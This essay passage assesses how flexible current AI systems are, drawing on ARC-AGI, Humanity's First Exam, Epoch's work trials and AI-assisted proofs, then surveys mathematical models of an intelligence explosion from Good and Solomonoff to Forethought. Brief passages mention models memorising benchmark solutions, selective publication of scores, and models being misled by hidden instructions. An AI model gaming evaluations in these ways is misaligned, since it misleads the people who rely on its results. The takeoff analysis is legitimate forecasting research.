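Genewein and colleagues think a major change is most likely to be necessary if some fault comes from training on large datasets collected in advance. The abstraction barrier is one candidate. Another is a fault that comes from learning to act by reading about what others did. Suppose doctors prescribed antibiotics after seeing a test result, but the records a model learns from omit the result. The model learns that patients who get antibiotics usually have an infection. When it then prescribes antibiotics itself, it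 may treat its own prescription as evidence of an infection, although it has seen no test result. More records of the same kind would not help, but a model that acted and saw the consequences could learn that its own prescriptions are not evidence of infection. Genewein and colleagues also mention that models hallucinate and are easily misled by instructions hidden in text. All of these faults have become less severe in newer models, but the researchers don't know whether that will continue.

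In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey in which 76% of 475 respondents, most of them academics, thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce general AI. The result records opinion at the time, but the approaches have since changed. Genewein and colleagues report that the stages after pretraining, which often include practice on artificial tasks, have begun to use as much computation as pretraining or more. The survey question also didn't separate people who expected a few additions to be enough from those who, like LeCun, wanted a different design.

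## What tests show about how flexible AI systems are

The people who answered that survey predicted what AI systems would be able to do. Researchers have since tested the systems on many problems meant to be new to them, and the best models now do better than most people on some of these tests.

### Puzzles and games without instructions

In 2019 Chollet, who judges intelligence by how efficiently a system learns, published 1,000 puzzles now known as ARC-AGI-1. As Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026) explain in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to apply that rule to a new grid and get every cell right. In one puzzle, short red lines are axes of symmetry, and the solver must draw pale blue diamonds around them.

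ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, has the same format but harder rules. One of its puzzles includes a key of coloured shapes, each with a different number of holes. The solver must paint each of the other shapes the colour of the key shape with the same number of holes. The key isn't labelled, so the solver has to recognise it.

ARC-AGI-3, which followed in March 2026, consists of simple video games without instructions. One is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The player has to learn by experimenting what each action does and how to win. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people who finished the same level.

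ARC Prize, the organisation behind the tests, says that people can solve all of these tasks, but this doesn't mean that each person can solve all of them. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the first version's hidden puzzles scored 97% and 98%. But paid online workers solved an average of 77% of a public set, and people who took the second version averaged 60%.

AI systems scored below 20% on the first version until 2024. The leading models scored under 1% on the third version when it came out. The table shows later results.

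| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | early 2026 | 96% | 84.6% | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 79% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

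Most of these figures come from ARC Prize's *Results*. That page doesn't label the setup for Fable's 97.7%, but it was evidently the adapted one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) gives Fable's score on the standard setup in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, and he quotes ARC Prize's figure of 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra in a later article.

In February 2026 Vahdati and colleagues saw the drop in scores from each version of the test to the next as a sign of "fundamental limitations" in how AI systems combine ideas. That drop has since almost disappeared for the best models, but it remains large for others. In November 2026 a model called Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% on the first version and 81.7% on the second, but only 2.6% on the third. Doing well on one kind of puzzle is therefore weak evidence that a model can explore an unfamiliar game.

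### What the adapted setup changes

The two setups use the same model but differ in how much of its earlier work they keep. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the standard software, as of July, discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but once the record passed 175,000 characters, the software dropped the oldest part too. OpenAI's version kept the reasoning and summarised the record when it grew too long. These changes raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

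GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with different software and 62.7% with the standard software. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* fairly criticises OpenAI for announcing general AI on the strength of the higher score, but the headline overstates the software's role. Most of the improvement in OpenAI's scores must have come from the model, because its best score on the hidden games with the standard software rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in under two months. Much the same change in software had taken GPT-5.6 Sol only to 38.3%, though on different games.

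The adapted setup seems fairer for comparing AI with people, because nobody makes human players forget their reasoning after every move. It also adds no knowledge of the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* nevertheless says that a future general AI should succeed with the standard setup. The standard scores measure how well a model decides what to write down for later, which would matter a lot in a job that lasts for months, because no software can keep every thought. Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard setup but loses to it on the adapted one, which suggests that playing well and taking good notes are partly separate skills.

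Even the standard scores may be better than a typical person's. OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's records that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. The comparison is rough because the models' scores are for hidden games and OpenAI has an interest in the result. But ARC Prize itself found that GPT-6 Astra, with the adapted setup, needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected that models would need much more trial and error than people, even after the models learned to win.

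This is strong evidence that the best systems can learn something unfamiliar quickly, at least within a game. It doesn't show that they learn as efficiently as people overall, because the score counts only experience inside the game, not the model's training. Developers can also practise on the 25 public games. And every game has fixed rules and a definite way to win, so ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but does not claim that Astra is general AI.

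### Easy questions, asked again and again

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) looked for easy questions that models get wrong. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

The exam has 544 questions in groups of four. The questions in a group differ in details, such as names or the layout of a picture, but require the same skill. The researchers asked 18 models each question six times, without letting them use tools. They then calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in a row.

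On a single try, the top five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly. On the stricter measure, they averaged 86%. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92%, while Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 91% on a single try to 63%. Small error rates add up quickly over 16 answers, so the stricter measure matters to anyone who wants to leave a model to work alone.

Vision errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, mostly because models misjudged a position or direction or miscounted objects. Extra reasoning barely helped, because thinking longer can't make up for misreading the picture. When the researchers made Gemini 4 Carbon reason less, its strict score fell by 42 percentage points on mathematical and rule-following questions but by only 3 points on vision.

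About 8% of the wrong answers show inflexibility more directly, because the model either gave the standard answer to a well-known riddle although a crucial detail was different, or accepted a false premise. Most other failures look more like lapses than missing abilities, because a model that failed one question in a group was only slightly more likely to fail the others.

The exam doesn't show that people are more reliable than the best models. Individual people answered the original question in each group correctly 90.8% of the time, which is below the leading models' scores on a single try. Nobody tested people for consistency, but if a person had an independent 90.8% chance of getting each answer right, they would get 16 in a row only about 21% of the time. The question selection also favoured people. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of several earlier models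 had failed it, and kept a group only if at least three out of four people had solved its original question.

People and models make different kinds of mistakes. Of all the questions the researchers considered, people did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right. People did very well at counting objects, where models were weak. An employer who replaced people with models would therefore get fewer mistakes of one kind and more of another, and might not have procedures for catching the new ones.

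### Marks and real work

High marks can also come from faults in a test. Landgrebe and Smith give the example of SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems that developers often cited when they released a model. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, after its staff examined 138 problems that a strong model kept failing and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some automatic checks rejected correct programs, which made models look worse than they were. Models from several companies could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory, which made them look better than they were.

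Other signs of leaks are subtler. In one study, researchers hid a wrong option from a multiple-choice question and some commercial models could guess it, which is hard to explain unless the models had seen the question before. Companies have also privately tested many versions of a model on a public ranking and published only the best result. Landgrebe and Smith explain such cases by Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being good when people make it their target.

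Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, add that most tests contain only tasks that are easy to mark. They work at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, and instead gave models some of the group's own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The models had to find the relevant background and use tools, and Epoch judged the results by the standards it applies to its staff. In October the two best models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, met 65% of the requirements on average.

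Epoch published a second round in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models met the standard for an employee on any task. When graded by hand, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two are about equal on Epoch's index of ordinary test scores. Two Claude models did as well as Epoch would expect of a contractor on one task, which was to analyse a data centre.

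In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. This last fault may be the most serious, because a model that can't recognise better work can't identify what to improve. A model finds out whether it has won an ARC game, and in programming it can run the program, but a research article gives no such signal.

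Epoch's trial is much closer to a job than any puzzle is, but it covers a few tasks at one organisation, and its standard is so demanding that most people would also fail to meet it without training. A fairer comparison would be with a new employee in the first week, who might do no better than the models.

### Mathematics nobody had done before

Leaks and practice can't explain a proof that nobody had found. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts in which an unreleased model solved or made progress on more than 370 mathematical problems. *Retraction Watch* reported that the company withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. It therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of them, with almost no human help once someone had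 chosen the problems.

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, limits how far the number of primes below a given point can stray from a standard estimate. In August 2026, Anthropic gave the problem to its model Claude, which failed to solve it but produced a smaller new result. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, then found a proof with Claude and released it on 20 November. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites an account of months of repeated work under expert guidance. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) describes how Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together. Alpöge credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

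The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers checked it within a day. They confirmed that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis, that the code compiles, and that it proves exactly this statement. Several independent checking programs then accepted the whole proof.

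This work shows that an AI system can combine a vast range of known mathematics in new ways and keep a very long argument free of errors. One number theorist quoted by Torres thought the proof drew on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, far more than any one person has mastered. AI systems can also go against accepted opinion. Quanta Magazine describes an AI-assisted discovery of a mathematical object that an influential 1996 paper had ruled out. Mathematicians now think the paper was wrong.

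People still supplied much of the direction. Alpöge chose where to look, and OpenAI's system solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow in September using an approach that two mathematicians had developed, Scientific American reported. No one yet fully understands the Riemann proof, so it is too early to say whether it contains new concepts as well as new combinations. Michael Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), still takes 13 steps of the argument for granted. If mathematicians eventually find that Claude contributed a fruitful new concept to the proof, that would be strong evidence against the abstraction barrier.

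Mathematics also suits AI systems unusually well, because a computer can reject a bad proof immediately. Results in mathematics are therefore much weaker evidence of how well the systems would perform in an unfamiliar workplace.

### A scorecard of ten abilities

Success in one field is weak evidence of ability in others, so some researchers have tried to measure many abilities at once. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines general AI as a system that matches the range and skill of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from more than a century of human intelligence tests. The list has ten areas, each worth 10% of the score: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them accurately, vision, hearing and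 speed.

On this scale, GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but only 4 out of 10 for vision. Both models scored zero for storing long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that developers can hide this gap by giving a model a huge amount of text to reread.

These scores are out of date. GPT-5 lost marks on reasoning about new problems, but later models have mastered all three versions of ARC-AGI. The pattern of weaknesses has changed less than the total scores. Vision remains a weakness in Humanity's First Exam, and the leading models' weights still don't change during use.

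The equal weights are a choice, and the total score can mislead. Two systems could both score 90%, with one lacking only speed, which faster chips could supply, and the other unable to remember anything it learned yesterday. The second would be far less useful in most jobs.

### What would change people's minds

Someone who doubts that AI systems are flexible should be impressed if one system could take up several ordinary jobs its developer had not trained it for, work in them for a year, and improve as much as new hires did. The system would be allowed to keep notes, but its developer would not be allowed to retrain it for each job. Success should be hard to measure in some of the jobs, because otherwise Landgrebe and Smith could say that the system had only mastered another closed world.

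General AI soon would look less likely if scores kept rising on tests that a computer can mark but stopped rising on work like Epoch's, though this pattern would have to last several generations of models to mean much. Anthropic's models show no sign of it yet, since Fable's average at Epoch rose from 65% to 82% in one version, but OpenAI's average stayed at 65% between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

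A single passed test has rarely changed anyone's mind, largely because people design tests around human abilities. Someone who can prove a new theorem can almost certainly also count the mugs in a photograph, so a short examination reveals a lot about a person. An AI system may be able to do one but not the other. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" general AI because it matches experts at many tasks on a computer but falls well behind people in parts of others. So when a system passes a test, critics can usually point to something easy that it still can't do, and enthusiasts can complain that the critics have changed the standard.

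A new test reveals real weaknesses, but researchers who keep only the questions that models fail are bound to find some. How long each new test stays hard for models is more informative. ARC-AGI-1 stayed hard for about five years, ARC-AGI-2 for about one, and ARC-AGI-3, with the adapted setup, for less than six months. ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and self-improvement, which most people would also do badly at.

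## The original argument that faster hardware would speed up its own improvement

The oldest argument for a takeoff began as a remark about intelligent machines and was only later applied to faster hardware. It doesn't depend on any test results.

### From Good's machine to Solomonoff's equations

In 1951 Turing predicted that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" (Muehlhauser, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, 2012). Good gave a reason in his 1965 article. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every person at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, so Good called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

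This argument implies that machines would keep improving, but it doesn't establish how quickly. Each machine might take 30 years to design the next, or might design one that is only slightly better. The argument is also about how clever the machines are, not how fast their hardware runs.

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, put dates on the process. Ray Solomonoff was a physicist by training who worked on the theory of machine learning. He started from the observation that the price of computing halved about every four years, and assumed that the rate of improvement was proportional to the number of computer scientists. Once machines could do a computer scientist's work, cheaper computing would buy more scientists, who would make computing cheaper still. He wrote this as two equations:

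dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

Here c is the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both equal 1 at the start. R is the amount spent each year on artificial scientists. The constant A is (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173, which makes x double every four years if the community never grows.

Under these equations, c becomes infinite at a finite date for any positive budget. If R is 1, a year's budget would buy as much research capacity at the starting price as the whole human community has, and c becomes infinite after about four and a half years. With a tenth of that budget it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21 and a half. A budget 100 times smaller makes the wait less than five times longer because the feedback eventually matters far more than the initial spending.

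Solomonoff used the middle budget for his forecast, and predicted only that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. He didn't expect anything to become infinite, and warned that infinities in science usually mean the equations have stopped being valid. In his argument, the number of artificial scientists grows without any of them having to think faster.

### A series that adds up to four years

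The best-known version of the argument is simpler. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became known for his work on the dangers of AI, published it in a 1996 online essay that Chalmers quotes. People often trace this version to Solomonoff, but its series of dates is not in his essay.

Suppose that human designers double the speed of computer chips every two years. AI designers as good as the human ones then take over, and they run on the chips they design. They start at human speed, so their first doubling takes two years. They now think twice as fast, and the next two years' worth of work takes them one year. The doubling after that takes six months, then three months, and so on. The total time is

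2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

After n doublings, 4/2ⁿ years remain until the end of the fourth year. After ten doublings, the designers are about 1,000 times as fast as people, and about a day and a half remains. After twenty, they are about a million times as fast, and in the model infinitely many more doublings occur in the remaining two minutes.

The arithmetic is correct, so any doubt has to concern the assumptions:

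1. AI designers can do everything that human chip designers do, and no step waits for a person.
2. Doubling the speed of the chips doubles the speed at which the designers think.
3. The whole two years is thinking time. Making the chips, testing them and moving the designers onto them takes no time of its own.
4. Each doubling takes as much thought as the one before, however many improvements the designers have already used up.
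5. The human rate of one doubling every two years came from a fixed number of designers working at a fixed speed.
6. Money, energy and materials never run out, and chips can keep getting faster without limit.
7. Nobody stops the process.

Within months, the economist Robin Hanson (1996) objected on a mailing list that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky had not shown that each doubling of computer power would keep taking two years of the designers' own time. In the same discussion, Kitchen (1996) answered the first point by arguing that machines that already match human designers need only become faster, not smarter.

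But Kitchen agreed with Hanson's second point. Human designers had never worked at a fixed speed, because they used each generation of computers to simulate circuits and check designs for the next. Their numbers had also grown greatly. If an ever larger and better-equipped workforce produced only steady doublings, a fixed workforce would have taken longer and longer for each doubling. Kitchen expected intelligent machines to shorten the doubling time but not to make it keep shrinking.

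This objection seems correct about the history, but it doesn't show that the loop would be weak once machines were the designers. *Sustained Strong Recursion* illustrates the difference with a saver who buys a $100 bond every year. The bonds add to the saver's income, but a $10,000 windfall wouldn't change how much the saver invests the next year, so the feedback is weak. It would be strong only if the saver reinvested all the extra income. Better computers gave chip engineers better tools, but the engineers still thought at the same speed. A machine that did the engineers' thinking would benefit much more directly from faster hardware.

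The link between chip speed and thinking speed is also less simple than it looked in 1996. Since about 2005, manufacturers have improved chips mainly by making them do more operations at once, while the speed of individual steps has risen slowly. Neural networks can use some of this extra capacity to think faster, but using it to run more copies is often easier.

In *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, Yudkowsky (1998) said that he meant the series to introduce positive feedback, and that it did not describe a plausible situation. He saw no justification for assuming that the doublings could continue forever. But he thought the series was too pessimistic in one way, because it left out entirely new kinds of hardware and any gain in intelligence.

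### How fast the machines have to improve

Repeated doubling is more than the argument needs. The roboticist Hans Moravec worked out how much less would do, and Ord restates his result in terms of generations of machines. Suppose that the first machine takes two years to design its successor, and that a machine twice as fast takes half as long. If the nth machine is n² times as fast as the first, the total time is

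2 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …) ≈ 3.3 years

If the nth machine is only n times as fast, the total is

2 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …)

This sum has no limit. The terms after ½ can be split into groups that each add up to more than ½: 1/3 and 1/4, then the four terms from 1/5 to 1/8, then the next eight, and so on. The groups never run out, so the total eventually exceeds any number.

| Generations completed | Years if speed doubles each time | Years if the nth machine is n² times as fast | Years if the nth machine is n times as fast |
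|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 3.996 | 3.10 | 5.9 |
| 100 | 4.00 | 3.27 | 10.4 |
| 1,000 | 4.00 | 3.29 | 15.0 |
| Infinitely many | 4 | 3.29 | never |

If the nth machine is n² times as fast as the first, the percentage gain shrinks in every generation. The second machine is four times as fast as the first, but the hundredth is only about 2% faster than the ninety-ninth. The total time is still finite because each generation's time falls quickly enough. It is even shorter than for doubling because the early gains are larger. If the nth machine is only n times as fast as the first, speed still grows roughly exponentially over time. Speed would have to grow only very slightly faster per generation than in this case to produce a singularity.

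Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, assumed that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the world's total computing power. If computing power is proportional to knowledge, knowledge grows exponentially. But better knowledge might both make each computer faster and allow more computers to be built. If speed and number each rise in proportion to knowledge, total computing power rises with the square of knowledge, and the model has a singularity. Moravec had expected such modest assumptions to give tame growth.

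### The standard growth equation

Most later models of self-improvement start from a general form of this idea:

dA/dt = kAʳ

A is the ability of the AI systems, and dA/dt is how fast that ability is increasing. The constant k sets the overall pace. The exponent r measures how strongly present ability contributes to further progress. If r is 1, doubling A doubles the rate of increase, and if r is 2, it quadruples that rate.

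For r = 1, the solution is A(t) = A₀eᵏᵗ, where A₀ is the initial ability. This is exponential growth, so every doubling takes the same time.

For r = 2, the equation can be rearranged as dA/A² = k dt. Adding up both sides from the start to time t gives

1/A₀ − 1/A = kt

and therefore

A(t) = A₀/(1 − kA₀t)

As t approaches 1/(kA₀), the bottom of the fraction approaches zero and A grows without limit.

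Dividing the original equation by A shows why every r above 1 has this effect. The percentage growth rate is kAʳ⁻¹, which rises with A if r is greater than 1. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2ʳ⁻¹, so each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the last one took, and infinitely many doublings take a finite total time. When r is 2, the fraction is one half, which gives Yudkowsky's series again. When r is 1.1, each doubling takes about 93% as long as the last, so if the first takes two years, A becomes infinite after about 30 years. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether r is slightly above or slightly below 1, and r would be lower if research gets harder as a field advances.

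In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) also tried describing the feedback with a growth rate of A(1 + ln A), which rises only slightly faster than A itself. Starting from 1, A reaches about 6 after one unit of time, 600 after two and 190 million after three, but it is finite at every date. According to Ord, the inventor Ray Kurzweil thought this kind of growth more plausible because he didn't see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

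Human history may contain an example of such a loop. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) describes a model by the economist Michael Kremer in which more people have more ideas, which improve technology, and better technology produces more food, which supports more people. Population then follows the growth equation with r equal to 2. Kremer found that for most of the last million years the population growth rate was roughly proportional to population, as the model implies. In the 1970s the growth rate fell below what the model predicts. Richer families were having fewer children, so extra output no longer led to extra people.

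Economists have often chosen equations that rule out a singularity, because infinite knowledge is impossible, but Sandberg sees no reason a model must hold forever. Kremer's model fitted a very long period, then failed when one part of the loop stopped working. The same could happen with AI, and we can't tell from the equation how much ability would have increased by then.

### Faster is not the same as cleverer

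In the growth equation, A can stand for speed or for cleverness, but evidence about one is not evidence about the other. A beginner who had a year to think about each move would play much better chess but could still lose to a grandmaster.

Marcus Hutter, who devised the universal scale of intelligence with Legg, made this point in a 2012 article, *Can Intelligence Explode?*. He imagines a society of minds that live in a simulated world on a computer. If someone doubles the computer's speed, the minds and their world both run twice as fast. The minds still have the same thoughts in the same order, so even infinite speed would not make them cleverer. Clocks inside the simulation show no change, and the minds could notice the difference only by looking out at our world, which would seem to have slowed down.

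In Yudkowsky's series, each doubling of hardware speed takes the designers two years of their own time, so the pace seems constant to them and explosive only to people outside.

Hutter's point means we can't infer cleverer minds from faster chips, but much of the practical argument still holds. The outside world wouldn't speed up with the designers, so they would have more time to think about each event in it. A researcher of ordinary human ability who thought 1,000 times as fast as a person could do a century's thinking in about five weeks. Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence by results, so a large group of such researchers might qualify even if no member was cleverer than a person. But the group would still have to wait for experiments, and might never think of something that required a better mind.

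### Chalmers on getting past the human level

Chalmers made a separate, two-step argument about the growth of intelligence. The *extension premise* is that if human-level AI exists, AI more intelligent than any person will follow soon after. His reason is that people will probably create human-level AI by an *extendible* method, one that they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Human reproduction is not extendible in this way, because better sex does not necessarily produce more intelligent babies.

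Copying a brain isn't clearly extendible either, because a more accurate copy is only more like the original. So although copying gives the best reason to think general AI is possible, it is one of the worst methods for going beyond the human level. Engineers might still run the copies faster or modify them. Training is much more promising, because developers keep finding ways to improve it and it has already taken AI past the human level in parts of mathematics.

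An opponent could say that human intelligence is at or near the highest level possible. Chalmers finds this hard to believe, since it would be surprising if evolution had reached the limit so recently.

The second step is Good's argument that AI slightly above the human level would lead to superintelligence. It relies on what Chalmers calls the *proportionality thesis*, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose that people build a system 10% more intelligent than themselves. If the thesis holds, that system can build one at least 10% more intelligent than itself. After 49 of these steps, the newest system is over 100 times as intelligent as a person.

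This argument doesn't show that the steps would be quick. At two years each, 49 steps take 98 years, and the growth is only exponential. Chalmers therefore combines the intelligence explosion with the speed explosion. If each system is 10% more intelligent than its designer and also runs twice as fast, all 49 steps take less than four years. Without physical limits, intelligence and speed would both become infinite at the end of the fourth year, but Chalmers says such limits exist.

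The thesis could fail even if much greater intelligence is possible. The gains might shrink with each new system, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, in which case the total gain would never exceed about 21%. More intelligent systems might also not be better designers. Chalmers replies that among people, small differences in design ability seem to have large effects. His example is Turing, whose work led to the computer, while an average person would have produced nothing comparable. The example isn't very strong, because Turing is a hand-picked case and built on many other people's work. In *New report: Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky later framed the question in terms of returns on investment, meaning how much more thinking power a system gets for the thinking power it puts in. Good's argument doesn't include the evidence needed to answer that question.

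The meaning of "10% more intelligent" is also unclear. Chalmers notes that the argument may work on one scale and fail on another. On a logarithmic scale, for example, repeated gains of 10% become equal additions, so exponential growth looks linear. A singularity would remain a singularity on this scale, because the logarithm of a quantity that becomes infinite also becomes infinite. He therefore gives a version that replaces intelligence with an ability, such as programming, that helps systems create successors with more of that ability. Other abilities that depend on it would explode too. Better programming might improve scientific reasoning, but it is less likely to improve wisdom.

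This version implies that general AI may not be strictly necessary for a takeoff. A system far below the human level in most respects could start the process if it was good enough at designing better systems. Chalmers knew of no clear example of such a system, and he thought people were the obvious starting point.

### More copies without any feedback

A weaker claim about hardware is that whoever owned a general AI could run more copies on more chips, and faster copies on faster chips, even if its design never improved again. Training the AI might be very expensive, but copying it would be cheap because, as Solomonoff noted, the contents of one machine's memory can be transferred to the next.

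Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows tenfold each year because of better hardware, higher spending and better algorithms. Ten more years at that rate would multiply it by ten billion. For every copy of an AI system that can run today, ten billion could then run, which is more than the number of people alive.

That figure is not realistic, because it also requires spending to keep growing. Ten years of growth at 2.5 times a year would multiply spending by about 9,500. Spending that started at only $100 billion a year would reach about $950 trillion a year, several times the world's annual economic output.

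Genewein and colleagues also estimate that better hardware and algorithms, without more spending, would cut the cost of running a given AI system at least fourfold a year. Work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. With a constant budget, an organisation that could afford 10,000 copies of a general AI this year could afford about ten million in five years.

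Each factor in the estimate could be too high or too low, and errors multiply over a decade. A general AI might need far more computation per copy than today's systems, and its owners might use much of their hardware for training and experiments. But even half the estimated number of doublings would cut the cost about a thousandfold in ten years.

Running an AI faster can speed up work that running more copies can't. A thousand copies can test a thousand drugs in simulation at once, but they can't finish a long proof a thousand times sooner if each step depends on the last. People who work in parallel also duplicate one another's efforts. Solomonoff thought a large machine would do better than a large group of people because its parts could share everything they knew without having to put it into words.

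Faster hardware, where the argument began, is the smallest of the three factors behind the tenfold growth. The computing power that a dollar buys grows by a factor of 1.5 each year, so it doubles about every 21 months, close to the two years in Yudkowsky's series. Better algorithms contribute more, and AI researchers can often try them without waiting for a new factory. If the copies worked on the algorithms that determined how much computing power they needed, each improvement would allow more copies to run and look for the next one. Ord calls this an "efficiency explosion", because the number of researchers could grow explosively while each stayed exactly as intelligent as before.

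## The current case for takeoff, and the objection that research gets harder

An efficiency explosion would come from software alone, but AI systems might also design better chips and, with the help of robots, build more of them. Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill treat software, chip design and chip production as three feedback loops in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how very capable AI could change the world.

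### Three ways for AI to improve AI

In the software loop, AI systems do the work of technical staff at AI companies. They find better training methods, data and tools, which lead to better AI systems. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work at companies such as NVIDIA, the chip manufacturer TSMC, and ASML, which makes machines for chip factories. Existing factories then produce better chips. In the chip production loop, robots mine the materials, build new factories and run them, so the number of chips grows too.

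| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance of acceleration from this loop alone | Chance with the earlier loops included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | All AI research and engineering | About three months to train a new model | 50% | 50% |
| Chip technology | All research on computer hardware | Many months to adapt factories and make the new chips | 65% | 75% |
| Chip production | All labour needed to build and run chip factories | Years to build a factory | 80% | 90% |

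"Acceleration" here means that each advance of a given size comes sooner than the one before. The percentages are very rough, and they leave out anything people might do to slow the process, such as regulation. If the three loops were independent, the chance that at least one would accelerate on its own would be 96.5%. Forethought's estimate of 90% is lower, which makes sense because the loops could fail together. For example, all three would be weak if extra intelligence did little to help research.

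Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect the software loop to start first. AI companies can record their own staff at work and use the records as training data, and a computer can often check whether a change to a program helped. Chip research is harder to automate because much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice and many experiments are physical. Chip production would probably come last, since it needs advanced robots. The loops with the longest delays are also the ones most likely to accelerate.

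### Harder research, but more researchers

None of these loops would accelerate if each new advance were too much harder to find than the last. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found this kind of difficulty in chip research. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and keeping up that pace had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

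In an earlier version of the paper, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) explain that they counted researchers by dividing the research spending of about 40 companies by the wage of highly skilled workers, which gives the number the money could have hired. They found similar patterns elsewhere. Research effort on soybean seed rose 23-fold between 1969 and 2009, but yields grew only slightly faster at the end than at the beginning. Across the American economy, research effort also rose 23-fold from the 1930s, but productivity growth didn't speed up.

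These are good reasons to doubt that progress accelerates just because more people work on it. But in a takeoff, the progress itself would supply the extra researchers. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025; "R&D" is research and development), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson imagine one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same computers can run two AI researchers.

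Suppose the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes 18. Two researchers need three months to write six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months to write 18, so progress slows down. Suppose instead the second doubling takes three papers and the third takes four and a half. The second doubling then takes six weeks and the third about five, and in the model infinitely many doublings fit into the first eight months. Research gets harder in both cases, but progress accelerates only if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last.

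Chips were far on the accelerating side of this line. Between 1971 and 2014, transistor density doubled about 21 times, while research effort rose 18-fold, or about four doublings. Density therefore doubled about five times for each doubling of research effort, and each doubling of density took about 14% more work than the one before.

If the researchers had been programs running on the chips, and if computation per dollar had risen in line with density, the same budget would have paid for about three million times as many researchers by the end, while the industry needed 18 times as many. So the figures that show chip research getting harder also suggest that an automated chip industry would have accelerated.

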